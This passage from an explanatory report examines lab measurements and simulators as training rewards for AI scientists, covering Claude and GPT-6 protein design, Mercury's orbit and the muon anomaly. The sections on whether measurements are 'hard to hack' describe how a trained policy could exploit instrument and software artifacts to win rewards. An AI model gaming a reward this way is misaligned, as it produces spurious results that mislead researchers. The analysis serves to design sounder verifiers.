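The scorpion project was the most selective. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how an unreleased Claude model designed small proteins from one prompt and four follow-ups. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) reports that the model generated 318,484 designs in 64 hours and chose 180 for testing, to which researchers added 31. Seventeen designs succeeded, covering four of the five toxins. None of the designs meant to bind several toxins at once met the standard for more than one. The tests used toxins made in a laboratory, not extracted from venom, and nobody has yet checked whether the binders stop a toxin from doing harm.

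OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets tested. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code, and specialized networks supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The binding rate for these designs, reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project, was much lower than the rate when GPT-6 started from small antibodies that already worked. GPT-6 redesigned the three binding loops of six of these antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound.

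#### What the score predicted

The figures of 27%, 11% and 8% can't be used to rank the models, because the target matters more than the designer. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes the largest project, in which 72 of 90 designs bound one immune receptor and 0 of 90 bound a bacterial protein. On another of the project's targets, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 designs in an earlier public competition.

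At the end of every campaign, Claude ranked its 30 designs for each target, mostly by the computed score, and the laboratories tested all 30. Of the designs ranked first, 49% bound their target, compared with 28% of all the designs in the same lists. The score was therefore useful for choosing which design to try, even within a group that the same kind of score had already selected.

The computed score was a poor guide to which targets would fail. The three least successful targets yielded 4 binders from 210 designs, but their median scores were between 0.68 and 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 for two targets with many more binders. Scores were also only weakly correlated with how tightly a design bound, with a rank correlation of 0.16.

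Claude did better than the 10–15% success rate that Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives as typical. In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) credits a better scoring network, ESMFold2, which had come out only months earlier and which the prompt told Claude to use. Shanehsazzadeh's preliminary tests fit this explanation. On 3,532 older designs with known results, ESMFold2 separated binders from non-binders better than AlphaFold 3 did, and a combination with a third network did better still. If Wilke is right, much of the gain in real success came from a better verifier.

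### Making the experiment the reward

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, an author of both the GNoME and the A-Lab papers, want to use laboratory measurements as the reward for training language models. Their company, Periodic Labs, raised $300 million to build the laboratories. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus says that they would replace the graders used for mathematics and code with physical experiments. The model could still run quantum simulations as a tool, but the reward would depend on the experimental result when the two disagree.

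They give several reasons why existing data isn't enough. One of their engineers looked up the published values of a physical property and found that they ranged over many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values can learn their spread, but not which one is right. Journals also rarely publish failed experiments, though a failure under known conditions is useful information. Finally, even the best scientists are wrong at first and have to try again, which a model can't do without running experiments, however much text it was trained on.

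The founders planned to start with powder synthesis, the method the A-Lab used, because a simple robot can mix powders and put them in a furnace. One measure of progress is the highest temperature at which a new material superconducts. The record at ordinary pressure is about 135 degrees above absolute zero.

*Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (Physics Today, March 2026) listed new superconductors among the company's goals but reported no results, so the case for experimental rewards currently depends on other laboratories' findings.

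### Is a measurement hard to hack?

Cubuk says that a reward from measured properties is "hard to hack." A policy can't change the laws of nature, and an experiment has no simplified contact model to exploit. But a program still has to compute the reward from the instrument's output.

The weak point in the A-Lab was the program that interpreted the diffraction data. The diffractometer probably recorded the peaks correctly, but the software's conclusion that they came from a new compound is disputed. The A-Lab didn't train a policy on these conclusions. If it had, and if Leeman and colleagues are right, the policy would have been rewarded mainly for making known materials. The reward would also have favored targets that are easily confused with common materials, since those are easy to make and pass the software's check.

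How serious this is depends on how much interpretation it takes to turn an instrument's measurement into a reward. Measuring a metal's strength takes little, since a machine pulls on a sample until it breaks, but identifying the compound in a powder requires a model of every compound it might be.

In 2023 a Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 superconducts at room temperature, based partly on a sharp drop in its resistance. In *First order transition in LK-99 containing Cu2S*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) traced a similar drop to copper sulfide, an impurity whose structure changes at about 110°C. An AI rewarded for producing a sudden drop in resistance would have earned the reward because of the impurity, even without a superconductor. A magnetic test helps because superconductors also expel magnetic fields, but ordinary magnetism can make that test misleading too.

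Protein tests have similar artifacts. Shanehsazzadeh sent the designs to two laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, which used different formats and didn't see each other's data. Their results agreed for 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. At Twist, one design appeared to bind a virus protein and produced acceptable curves. But its signal rose and fell in rectangular steps, and the same steps appeared when the laboratory used an unrelated protein. The solution had changed how the sensor reflected light, and nothing had bound. Another target clumped and stuck to the sensors regardless of the design, so Shanehsazzadeh discarded the results for all 120 designs against it.

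A policy rewarded for a strong sensor signal could learn to produce such cases, for example by designing proteins that stick to everything. Testing each design against an unrelated protein removes much of that incentive, and testing it in a second laboratory with a different method removes more. Shanehsazzadeh's labels also combined computed measures with two independent visual readings of every design that showed any response, and no label changed on the computed measures alone. A training run might need such readings for a hundred thousand designs, and if a program did them, a policy could learn to exploit the program's errors.

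### Time, money and damage

Kyle Cranmer objected to reinforcement learning on physical systems because even a harmless experiment takes time and money. EconoTimes' *Citrini Says Lab Costs Nearly Triple Computing in Claude Protein Test* (2026) reports that the investment research firm Citrini paid just under $150,000 for the scorpion project's laboratory work and $49,997 for its computing. The laboratory work cost about $711 for each of the 211 designs tested, roughly 4,500 times the 16 cents of computing for each of the 318,484 designs generated.

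At these prices, a training run with experimental rewards alone is unaffordable. Sim2Reason's main runs used about 6,400 questions. If each question needed 16 scored answers, as in DeepSeek's procedure, the roughly 102,000 scores would cost about $16,000 by computer and $73 million in the laboratory. According to Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*, the company tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks. Testing 102,000 designs in consecutive batches of that size, at three weeks per batch, would take nearly five years.

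Some experiments are much faster. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, describes *AI Scientists' Last Exam*, a test in which language models direct automated laboratory equipment. Its tasks include mixing a formulation that responds correctly to acidity and inferring a chemical constant from several light measurements. The first round included 4,079 experiments in 46,626 minutes, an average of about 11 minutes each. The organizers chose the tasks partly for their low cost and quick results, so this average doesn't apply to making a new crystal or protein.

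Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad's example of a melted beam pipe concerns physical damage that no budget covers. On the same panel, David Silver, who led the development of Google DeepMind's Go programs, suggested using reinforcement learning where mistakes are small, so that a system can learn from them how to avoid big ones (Harris reports the exchange). Steering a proton beam doesn't meet that condition, but powder synthesis does for most ingredients, since a bad recipe wastes a crucible and a few hours of furnace time.

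Laboratory robots can also do damage, and current models do not reliably obey safety limits. In the *Last Exam*, no model fully passed the tasks that required optimizing a result while obeying safety constraints. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 41 out of 100. One precaution is to rehearse each step in a simulator. 机器之心's article mentions VERID, a Google system that tracks the robot arm, reagent volumes and remaining supplies in a digital copy of the laboratory. An agent can try a procedure in the copy, and a safety check can stop it before the real arm moves.

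### Dividing a budget between computing and experiments

At these prices, the practical approach is to let the simulator score nearly everything and save experiments for the cases where they would correct its scores most. To take one firm's actual costs as an example, Citrini budgeted $200,000 (Citrini, 2026, *Citrini Therapeutics*). It spent about $50,000 on the computing that produced the designs and $150,000 on 211 tests.

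Suppose the designs with the highest scores are of two kinds, say with two different shapes, and that the simulator overrates one of them. Designs of the overrated kind bind 2% of the time and the others 14%, but their scores are the same. (These rates are invented, though they reproduce the project's total.) A developer who divides all 211 tests equally can expect

105.5 × 0.02 + 105.5 × 0.14 ≈ 17 binders

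A developer who works in two rounds first tests 35 of each kind, which costs $50,000 and should yield about 0.7 binders of one kind and 4.9 of the other. The kind with more binders then gets the remaining 141 tests, for $100,000. With so few results in the first round, luck will point to the wrong kind about 2% of the time. Allowing for that, the expected total is

5.6 + 141 × 0.137 ≈ 25 binders

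The price is the same, but the wait is a few weeks longer. The first round has also produced about 64 failures that the simulator had scored as likely successes, and the simulator's developers rarely get this kind of data.

This correction is even more useful in training, where a policy may drift toward the overrated kind if that is easier to produce. If the developer lowers the scores of the overrated kind after the first round, the simulator can give better rewards for the next hundred thousand attempts at 16 cents each. But the new policy may then produce a third kind of design that the simulator overrates and no one has tested. The developer therefore has to save some of the 211 laboratory tests for each later round of training.

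Real errors are seldom so neatly divided. A developer would have to work out what the failures have in common from a few dozen results, and with five successes among 70 tests, many patterns fit by chance. It helps to choose some designs for the information their tests would give rather than for their scores, such as those on which several scoring networks disagree. It also helps to test a few designs for every target before testing many for any one. In Shanehsazzadeh's project, ten designs for the receptor with the 80% binding rate would almost certainly have included several binders, while ten for the bacterial protein would have included none. The computed scores had not revealed this difference.

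The *Last Exam* organizers have built a continuous version of this loop. Each laboratory site has a digital twin in which a model can try out many procedures, and only the selected ones run on the real equipment. The measurements then recalibrate the twin. Because laboratory equipment wears and drifts, a twin may stop matching its site, so the recalibration has to continue for as long as anyone trains on the twin's rewards.

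## Mercury's orbit: how a simulator of accepted laws scores a new law

Laboratory measurements can correct the constants in a digital twin, but they usually don't change its equations. That is enough if the equations are right. A claim that an accepted law is wrong is harder to judge, because a simulator built on that law can only compute what the law implies. Its score measures how far the claim departs from the law, which may be far even if the claim is true.

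Mercury's orbit is a good test of this argument because astronomers know what the accepted law predicted, what its successor predicts, and how Mercury moves.

### The missing 43 arcseconds

Mercury travels around the Sun in an ellipse, and the point closest to the Sun is its perihelion. The pull of the other planets slowly turns the ellipse, so the perihelion advances. Under Newton's law of gravity, Venus contributes about 278 arcseconds a century, Jupiter 154, Earth 90 and the other planets about 10, for a total of 532. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The observed advance is about 575.

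The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced a discrepancy of this kind in 1859. Thirteen years earlier he had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by computing where an unknown planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that position. He now proposed another planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades and never found it.

Einstein's general theory of relativity explains the difference without a new planet. In each orbit, it adds an advance (in radians) of

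6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse and e is its eccentricity, which measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, which shifts the perihelion by some 23 kilometers. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

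### Scoring the relativistic answer

Suppose a developer trains a language model on questions about Mercury's perihelion. A Newtonian simulator supplies the answers, and the tolerance is 5%, as in Sim2Reason. A model that answers correctly, using general relativity, gets these rewards:

| Quantity asked for, in arcseconds a century | Newtonian simulator | General relativity | Difference | Reward |
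|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance relative to the distant stars | 532 | 575 | 8% | 0 |
| Advance relative to the moving equinox | 5,557 | 5,600 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Advance not due to other planets | 0 | 43 | undefined | 0 |

Astronomers traditionally measure such angles from the spring equinox, a direction that shifts by about 5,025 arcseconds a century because the Earth's axis wobbles. That shift adds the same amount to both answers, so the 43 arcseconds between them become a much smaller fraction of the total. The correct answer earns no reward when measured relative to the stars. When measured relative to the equinox, it earns the same full reward as the Newtonian answer, so the reward can't be used to distinguish them.

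Changing the tolerance doesn't help. The simulator's own value always passes, so no tolerance can reward 575 and reject 532.

Training would also make the correct answer rarer. In DeepSeek's procedure, if 15 of 16 answers are the Newtonian 532 and one is the relativistic 575, each 532 gets a weight of about +0.26 and the 575 gets about −3.9. If the question instead measures the precession from the equinox, all 16 answers pass, so training doesn't favor either theory's answer.

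Astronomers avoid this problem by comparing the discrepancy with the measurement uncertainty instead of with the total advance. In Gerald Clemence's 1947 analysis, the uncertainty was about 1 arcsecond, so the 43-arcsecond gap was unmistakable however anyone measured the angles. A reward based on the observed value and its uncertainty would reject the Newtonian answer, but it would accept any explanation that produced the right number, including a planet Vulcan of suitable mass.

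### Three kinds of claim

How much a simulator can establish depends on the kind of claim. Some claims are about unknown consequences of accepted laws. In 1993 Cristopher Moore used a computer to look for new ways three equal masses could orbit each other under Newton's law, and found one in which they follow each other around a figure eight. Alain Chenciner and Richard Montgomery proved in 2000 that this orbit exists. A simulator can check and reward such a claim because its truth depends only on the laws.

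Le Verrier calculated that a planet with a certain mass and orbit would make Uranus move as observed, and a Newtonian simulator would confirm this. It would also confirm that a planet Vulcan with a suitable mass and orbit would turn Mercury's orbit by the amount that the known planets couldn't explain. Astronomers needed telescopes to learn that Neptune exists and Vulcan doesn't.

In other cases physicists know the laws but can only approximate what follows from them. Density functional theory is one example. Krys's *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* explains another, from particle physics. Calculating exactly how particles scatter off each other is too hard, so physicists compute the easiest terms first and then add increasingly complicated corrections. A claim that disagrees with such a calculation may be right even though the laws are right too, and a better calculation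 can settle whether it is.

Simulations of Mercury are approximate in this way as well. Many stepping schemes turn the ellipse slightly even when no other planet is present. A simulation can reveal the effect of relativity only if its numerical error stays well below 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, less than a ten-millionth of a full turn.

Leaving out a small known effect can also greatly change a simulation's result. In 2009 Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 possible futures of the solar system over five billion years. Mercury's orbit became dangerously elongated in about 1% of them. In similar simulations without general relativity, this happened in more than half.

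Smaller time steps don't help when the claim is that the laws are wrong. The Newtonian simulator would return 532 to more decimal places, and the relativistic answer would still receive no reward. No one can reliably sort claims into these three kinds in advance. In 1859, Mercury's extra advance could have come from a mistake in the calculation, an unseen planet or a failure of Newton's law.

### What a simulation adds to knowledge

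Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establishing that the model is true, which is much stricter than what engineers mean by the word.

One of their reasons is that natural systems are open, so a model needs inputs that nobody knows completely, such as the shape of the Sun. In 1967 Robert Dicke and Mark Goldenberg reported that the Sun bulges enough at its equator to cause about 3 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, which would have undermined the agreement with general relativity. Later measurements found a far smaller bulge. Another reason is that different models can produce the same output. A Newtonian model with Vulcan and a relativistic model without it would give the same result for Mercury's perihelion. Oreskes and her coauthors still allowed that agreement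 with observations can support a model.

Eric Winsberg argues in *Science in the Age of Computer Simulation* (2010) that trust in simulations, even where there is little data to compare them with, comes from what people already know about building good models, including well-tested theory and techniques that have worked before. For a simulation of Mercury, much of that knowledge is Newton's law and its long record of success, so the simulation's output can't count as independent support for that law.

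*Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation* (Wendy Parker, 2020) describes a simulation's result as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence for a hypothesis exists. That other evidence is the observations behind the simulator's laws and inputs. People can still learn something new from the result, because they may not have worked out what those observations imply. Parker's account fits the figure-eight orbit well and also explains why the Newtonian result of 532 is weak evidence against 575. The observations that supported Newton's law came almost entirely from conditions in which relativity makes no measurable difference.

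### Training in worlds with different laws

One reply to the argument is that a developer can deliberately write false laws into a simulator and reward an AI for discovering them. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 tasks of this kind in 12 areas of physics. In one altered law, gravity weakens with the distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. The AI chooses experiments, receives the simulated results and submits a formula. It has to rely on those results because a textbook answer would be wrong.

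NewtonBench is a test, but the same simulators could supply a reward for training. The choice of reward would matter. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes two scores for its tasks. One is a judgment of whether the submitted formula is equivalent to the hidden one, ignoring the values of physical constants. The other is a prediction error:

error = √(average of [ln(predicted + 1) − ln(true + 1)]²)

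In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016 to explain Mercury's orbit. Even if the distance grows tenfold, the ratio between the two laws' forces changes by less than one part in two million. The prediction error would be practically zero, although only Hall's law accounts for Mercury's extra advance.

Other benchmarks make the search more realistic. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses 14 simulated scenes with one altered law each, plus a scene with ordinary physics, where a model that reports a new law is wrong. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 worlds, some of which contain hidden particles. The AI has to work out whether an odd motion comes from an unseen body or an unfamiliar force, as astronomers did with Uranus and Mercury. To pass, it needs accurate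 predictions and an explanation that scores at least 90% on an expert's rubric. The best models available in early 2026 passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed those with hidden structure. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 118 scientific problems, each in a real and an invented version. In the real version, a model looked for a formula that fit existing scientific data. In the invented version, it experimented in a simulator whose hidden law was a modified form of a published formula. GPT-6 recovered the hidden laws best, scoring 72% on a scale where the published formula alone earns 50% and the full hidden law earns 100%.

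Models that did well on one version tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.83. But across the problems that GPT-6 attempted, the correlation between its two scores was 0.06, so its success on the altered version of a problem barely predicted how well it would fit the real data for that problem. Fitting the data was also a poor indicator of scientific validity. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula had a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

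These worlds can teach a model to design informative experiments and to give up a familiar law when the results contradict it. But in every altered-law simulator, the correct law is one the designers thought of and could program. NewtonBench's kind of alteration could include Hall's exponent, but curved spacetime is much further from any change to a known formula.

Grading the explanation has the same limit. Suppose an AI multiplies Newton's force by 1 + 3v²/c², where v is the planet's sideways speed. This formula gives the relativistic advance for every planet without mentioning curved spacetime. An expert today could write a rubric that marks the explanation as incomplete, but no one could have written it before 1915.

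### Predicting orbits without learning the law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict motion accurately enough would discover the law by itself. The model was a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

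To test whether the model had learned Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the bodies. The other four samples each gave a different, equally meaningless formula. The search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

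Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the network's design explains much of this failure. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu's group used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, it encoded the shape of the ellipse, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton. With only two, it encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly.

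However, the network that used 100 positions made better predictions, so a reward for accuracy would have favored it over the one that had learned the force. Liu's group knew to use two positions because they already knew Newton's laws, under which a planet's position and velocity determine where it goes next.

Neither network could have discovered relativity, since Newton's law generated all the data. The simulation in Vafa's study also left out the pull between planets, so Mercury's perihelion would not have advanced at all, not even by the 532 arcseconds per century that Newton's law predicts. Each position bin was about 2.1 million kilometers wide, while relativity shifts Mercury's perihelion by about 9,600 kilometers in a century. A model can therefore predict positions in these data almost perfectly without any information about the effect that Newton's law could not explain.

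### Consistency and simplicity as partial checks

A new law also has to agree with the old one wherever measurements have confirmed the old one, and a Newtonian simulator can check this. General relativity adds less than a thousandth of an arcsecond a century to the precession of Neptune's orbit, so a developer could require any proposed law to match the simulator on the outer planets.

This kind of check exposed the flaw in Hall's proposal. His exponent advances an orbit's closest point by an extra 0.104 arcseconds per revolution, whatever the orbit's size. The Moon completes about 1,337 orbits a century, so its closest point to the Earth should advance by an extra 139 arcseconds in that time. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled this out by 1903.

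A consistency check can also reject the right theory if the person who sets it up makes a mistake. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts how this happened to Einstein. By 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close to the final equations of general relativity, but they abandoned them because the equations did not seem to reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. The mistake was in their assumption about what such gravity looks like. Einstein took about two more years to return to the equations. A reward that used the same check, with the same mistaken assumption, would have trained an AI to avoid the right answer.

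Simplicity is another partial check. Hall chose his exponent to fit Mercury's orbit, while Einstein's formula has no number that could be adjusted to fit it. A reward that penalizes adjustable constants would therefore favor Einstein's formula. But as Zahavy points out, a theory often looks simple only once it is finished. Adding Vulcan to Newton's system requires a mass and an orbit. Replacing gravity with curved spacetime at first makes the theory much more complicated, so a search that rewards simplicity at every step might stop at Vulcan.

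### Checking a derivation instead

Theoretical physicists often derive results mathematically, without a simulator. AI systems are now very good at this. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in different areas. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 without web access and 49 with it, at an average cost of less than $3 each for the 49.

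*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's score seemed lower at first, at nearly 90% of the problems. When the organizers gave it the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it identified subtle errors in the solutions, and the experts who had written them corrected them. A training reward based on the original answer key would have penalized several correct derivations.

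Checking a derivation has an advantage over running a Newtonian simulator because a derivation can start from any assumptions. A verifier that checks only the steps would accept 532 arcseconds per century as a consequence of Newton's law and 575 as a consequence of Einstein's. It wouldn't discourage the new theory, but it couldn't determine which theory describes Mercury.

The problems in *TheoPhysEval* require known techniques, and most involve working out the consequences of a given theory. One instead requires finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and no model solved it. This doesn't show that models are bad at finding laws, because it is only one problem and its wording partly caused the failures. Chandra and colleagues do stress that a physicist reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only late in the work, after constructing a theory and deciding which questions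 to answer with it.

Models also score much lower on unsolved problems. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because proposed solutions can be checked fairly clearly. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 14%. Many of these problems are unsolved because they are hard, not because they require new laws of nature.

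### Could a language model propose the new law?

The scoring problem arises only if an AI proposes a new law. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models can't propose one. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is deriving what follows from given rules, induction is finding a general rule in many examples, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks a current model could probably derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's starting assumptions, but could not have come up with them.

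Zahavy's main reason is that the data contained little evidence of a problem. Newton's law was extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed its one known failure on Vulcan. A model trained to reduce its prediction error would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein instead imagined a person in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects released in the box would seem to fall exactly as they do on Earth, which led him to treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent. Zahavy believes that this step depended on a physical sense of falling, which language models lack. He suggests giving AI systems interactive world models in which they can run such experiments.

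Critics mostly attack the claim that discovery requires physical experience. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that a single documented counterexample would refute this claim, though it would not show that current models are creative in general. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations from special relativity and quantum field theory by treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle. So imagining the box wasn't the only way to reach the equations, although quantum field theory did not exist in 1915.

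Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units. They say he had no data pointing to this idea and was responding to a contradiction in classical theory. The history doesn't support this account well, because Planck first found his radiation formula by fitting new infrared measurements made in Berlin, then looked for an explanation. His case is evidence that bodily experience isn't necessary, but it also shows how useful a clear mismatch with measurements can be.

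*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested a smaller part of Zahavy's claim. It gave 14 models problems whose stated constraints ruled out the answer they would normally give. Several models abandoned that answer and found a correct one. Einstein, however, had to decide for himself which constraints a theory of gravity should satisfy.

World models might help an AI propose a law, but they don't solve the scoring problem. Even an ordinary physics engine can reproduce Einstein's thought experiment. It uses the same mass to calculate an object's resistance to acceleration and its weight, so objects fall identically in a box on Earth and in a box accelerating at 9.8 m/s². An AI could notice this and infer, as Einstein did, that gravity bends light and slows clocks. A Newtonian engine would score both conclusions as errors.

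Zahavy may also underrate the role of Mercury. Einstein, by his own account, knew by the summer of 1915 that his 1913 theory gave the wrong orbit. That theory accounted for only about 18 of the 43 missing arcseconds. In November, a week before he presented his new equations in their final form, he found that they gave the right value. The 43 arcseconds helped him choose between two of his own theories, and he had that figure because astronomers had calculated the Newtonian prediction precisely enough to see what it left unexplained.

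## The muon and the collider: how physicists test accepted theory with simulations

Particle physicists deliberately look for discrepancies like Mercury's 43 arcseconds. They use a simulator to compute what accepted theory predicts for some quantity, then check the prediction against a measurement. They treat a mismatch as a possible sign of new physics.

The accepted theory is the Standard Model, which covers all known elementary particles and every force except gravity. On the panel that Harris reports, Kyle Cranmer said particle physics already predicts some quantities to multiple decimal places, so replacing its framework is "not low-hanging fruit" for an AI. When predictions are this precise, a flaw in the theory may show up only as a tiny discrepancy, and an error in the computation can easily be just as large.

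### The muon as a detector of unknown particles

A muon is a short-lived particle like an electron but about 207 times heavier. It behaves like a tiny magnet, and a number called g describes the magnet's strength. Paul Dirac's theory of the electron gave g as exactly 2. The true value is slightly larger, because other particles briefly appear and vanish around the muon and change how it responds to a magnetic field. Physicists record the excess as the anomalous magnetic moment:

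a = (g − 2) / 2

The muon's anomalous magnetic moment, a, is about 0.00116592. Every kind of particle contributes to it, including any that nobody has discovered. In most theories, the effect of a heavy new particle grows with the square of the mass of the particle being measured, so the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive to it as the electron.

At Fermilab, near Chicago, physicists stored muons in a ring-shaped magnet. If g were exactly 2, a muon's magnetic axis would turn at the same rate as its direction of travel. Because g is slightly larger than 2, the axis gains a full turn on the direction of travel about 229,000 times a second, and this rate is proportional to a and to the strength of the field. When a muon decays, it emits a positron, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off along the magnetic axis. The number of high-energy positrons therefore rises and falls at the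 rate the physicists want to measure.

### A gap of five standard deviations, and its disappearance

The table compares two predictions with the measurements available when each comparison was made, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The first prediction is the consensus published in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020), and its measurement comes from *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.20 ppm* (2023). The second prediction is the update by Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), published under the same main title. Its measurement combines older data from Brookhaven National Laboratory with Fermilab's final result, which was announced in June 2025 and is detailed in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026).

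| Comparison | Prediction | Measurement | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 prediction, 2023 measurement | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,055 ± 24 | 245 | 5.0 |
| 2025 prediction, final measurement | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 38 | 0.6 |

Particle physicists usually require a gap of five standard deviations to claim a discovery. If the uncertainties of the measurement and the prediction were both right, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Later, the measurement moved by only 16, while the prediction rose by 223, more than five times the uncertainty stated for it in 2020. The threshold guards against chance fluctuations in the data, but it can't correct for a prediction whose uncertainty has been underestimated.

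The gap of 38 would be less than one standard deviation even with the smaller uncertainty of the 2020 prediction, so the new prediction's lower precision isn't the reason the gap is insignificant. The agreement leaves room for new physics, since undiscovered particles could still contribute up to about 160 at 95% confidence, slightly more than the weak force does.

### What changed in the calculation

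Almost all of a comes from electromagnetism, which contributes 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2. The weak force adds 154.4 ± 0.4. The strong force, which binds quarks together, adds roughly 7,160 and nearly all of the uncertainty. Its largest term comes from photons that briefly turn into quarks and back near the muon. *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via e+e- measurements* (Zhang, 2026) lists this term as 6,931 ± 40 in the 2020 prediction and 7,132 ± 61 in the 2025 one. The increase of 201 accounts for 90% of the change in the total.

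In 2020 physicists did not compute this term from the equations of the strong force. They inferred it from experiments in which electrons and positrons collide, annihilate and produce pions and other particles made of quarks. The same physics determines how often a photon near a muon turns into quarks, so the measured rates can be added up over all collision energies:

term = constant × ∫ K(s) R(s) / s ds

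Here, s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) is the rate of producing such particles divided by the rate of producing muon pairs, and K(s) is a known function that gives the most weight to low energies. Collisions that produce two pions account for about 73% of the term.

The 2025 prediction replaced these data with lattice calculations, which simulate the strong force on a grid of points in space and time. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) explain how their group did this in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*. A grid introduces errors much as a time step does for a weight on a spring, so the group repeated the simulation at seven grid spacings h, from 0.13 down to 0.048 femtometers (a proton is about 1.7 femtometers across). They then fitted formulas such as

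computed value = A₀ + A₂h² + A₄h⁴

and took A₀, the value at zero spacing, as the answer. To take invented numbers, if a spacing of 0.10 gives 720, a spacing of 0.05 gives 714 and the error grows with h², then A₀ is 712.

The simulated box was also too small. In the group's 2017 calculation, the correction for a box 6 femtometers wide was the largest source of uncertainty, so the researchers later ran separate simulations in one 11 femtometers wide. They also tried many fitting formulas and subsets of the data, weighted each fit by its quality, and counted the spread among the fits as part of the uncertainty.

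Stokes and colleagues blinded their 2024 calculation by multiplying the data by unknown random numbers before the analysis and removing these factors only when the analysis was final. Without blinding, researchers who know the expected answer may keep looking for mistakes until they reach it and then stop. Fermilab's physicists blinded their measurement too. While analyzing the last three years of data, they found three corrections to their earlier results, including one for a sign error. All three shifted the measured value in the same direction, so it mattered that the team had decided on them before seeing the new result.

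### Where was the mistake?

Penn State's *Particle thought to break physics followed rules all along* (2026), which announces the publication of the group's lattice result, calls the old discrepancy "a fluke in calculation, not nature." The "not nature" part is probably right. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in their review *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, count 17 papers from eight independent lattice collaborations behind the 2025 value. The group's newest calculation, which uses collision data only at low energies where the experiments agree, differs from the measured value by 0.5 standard deviations.

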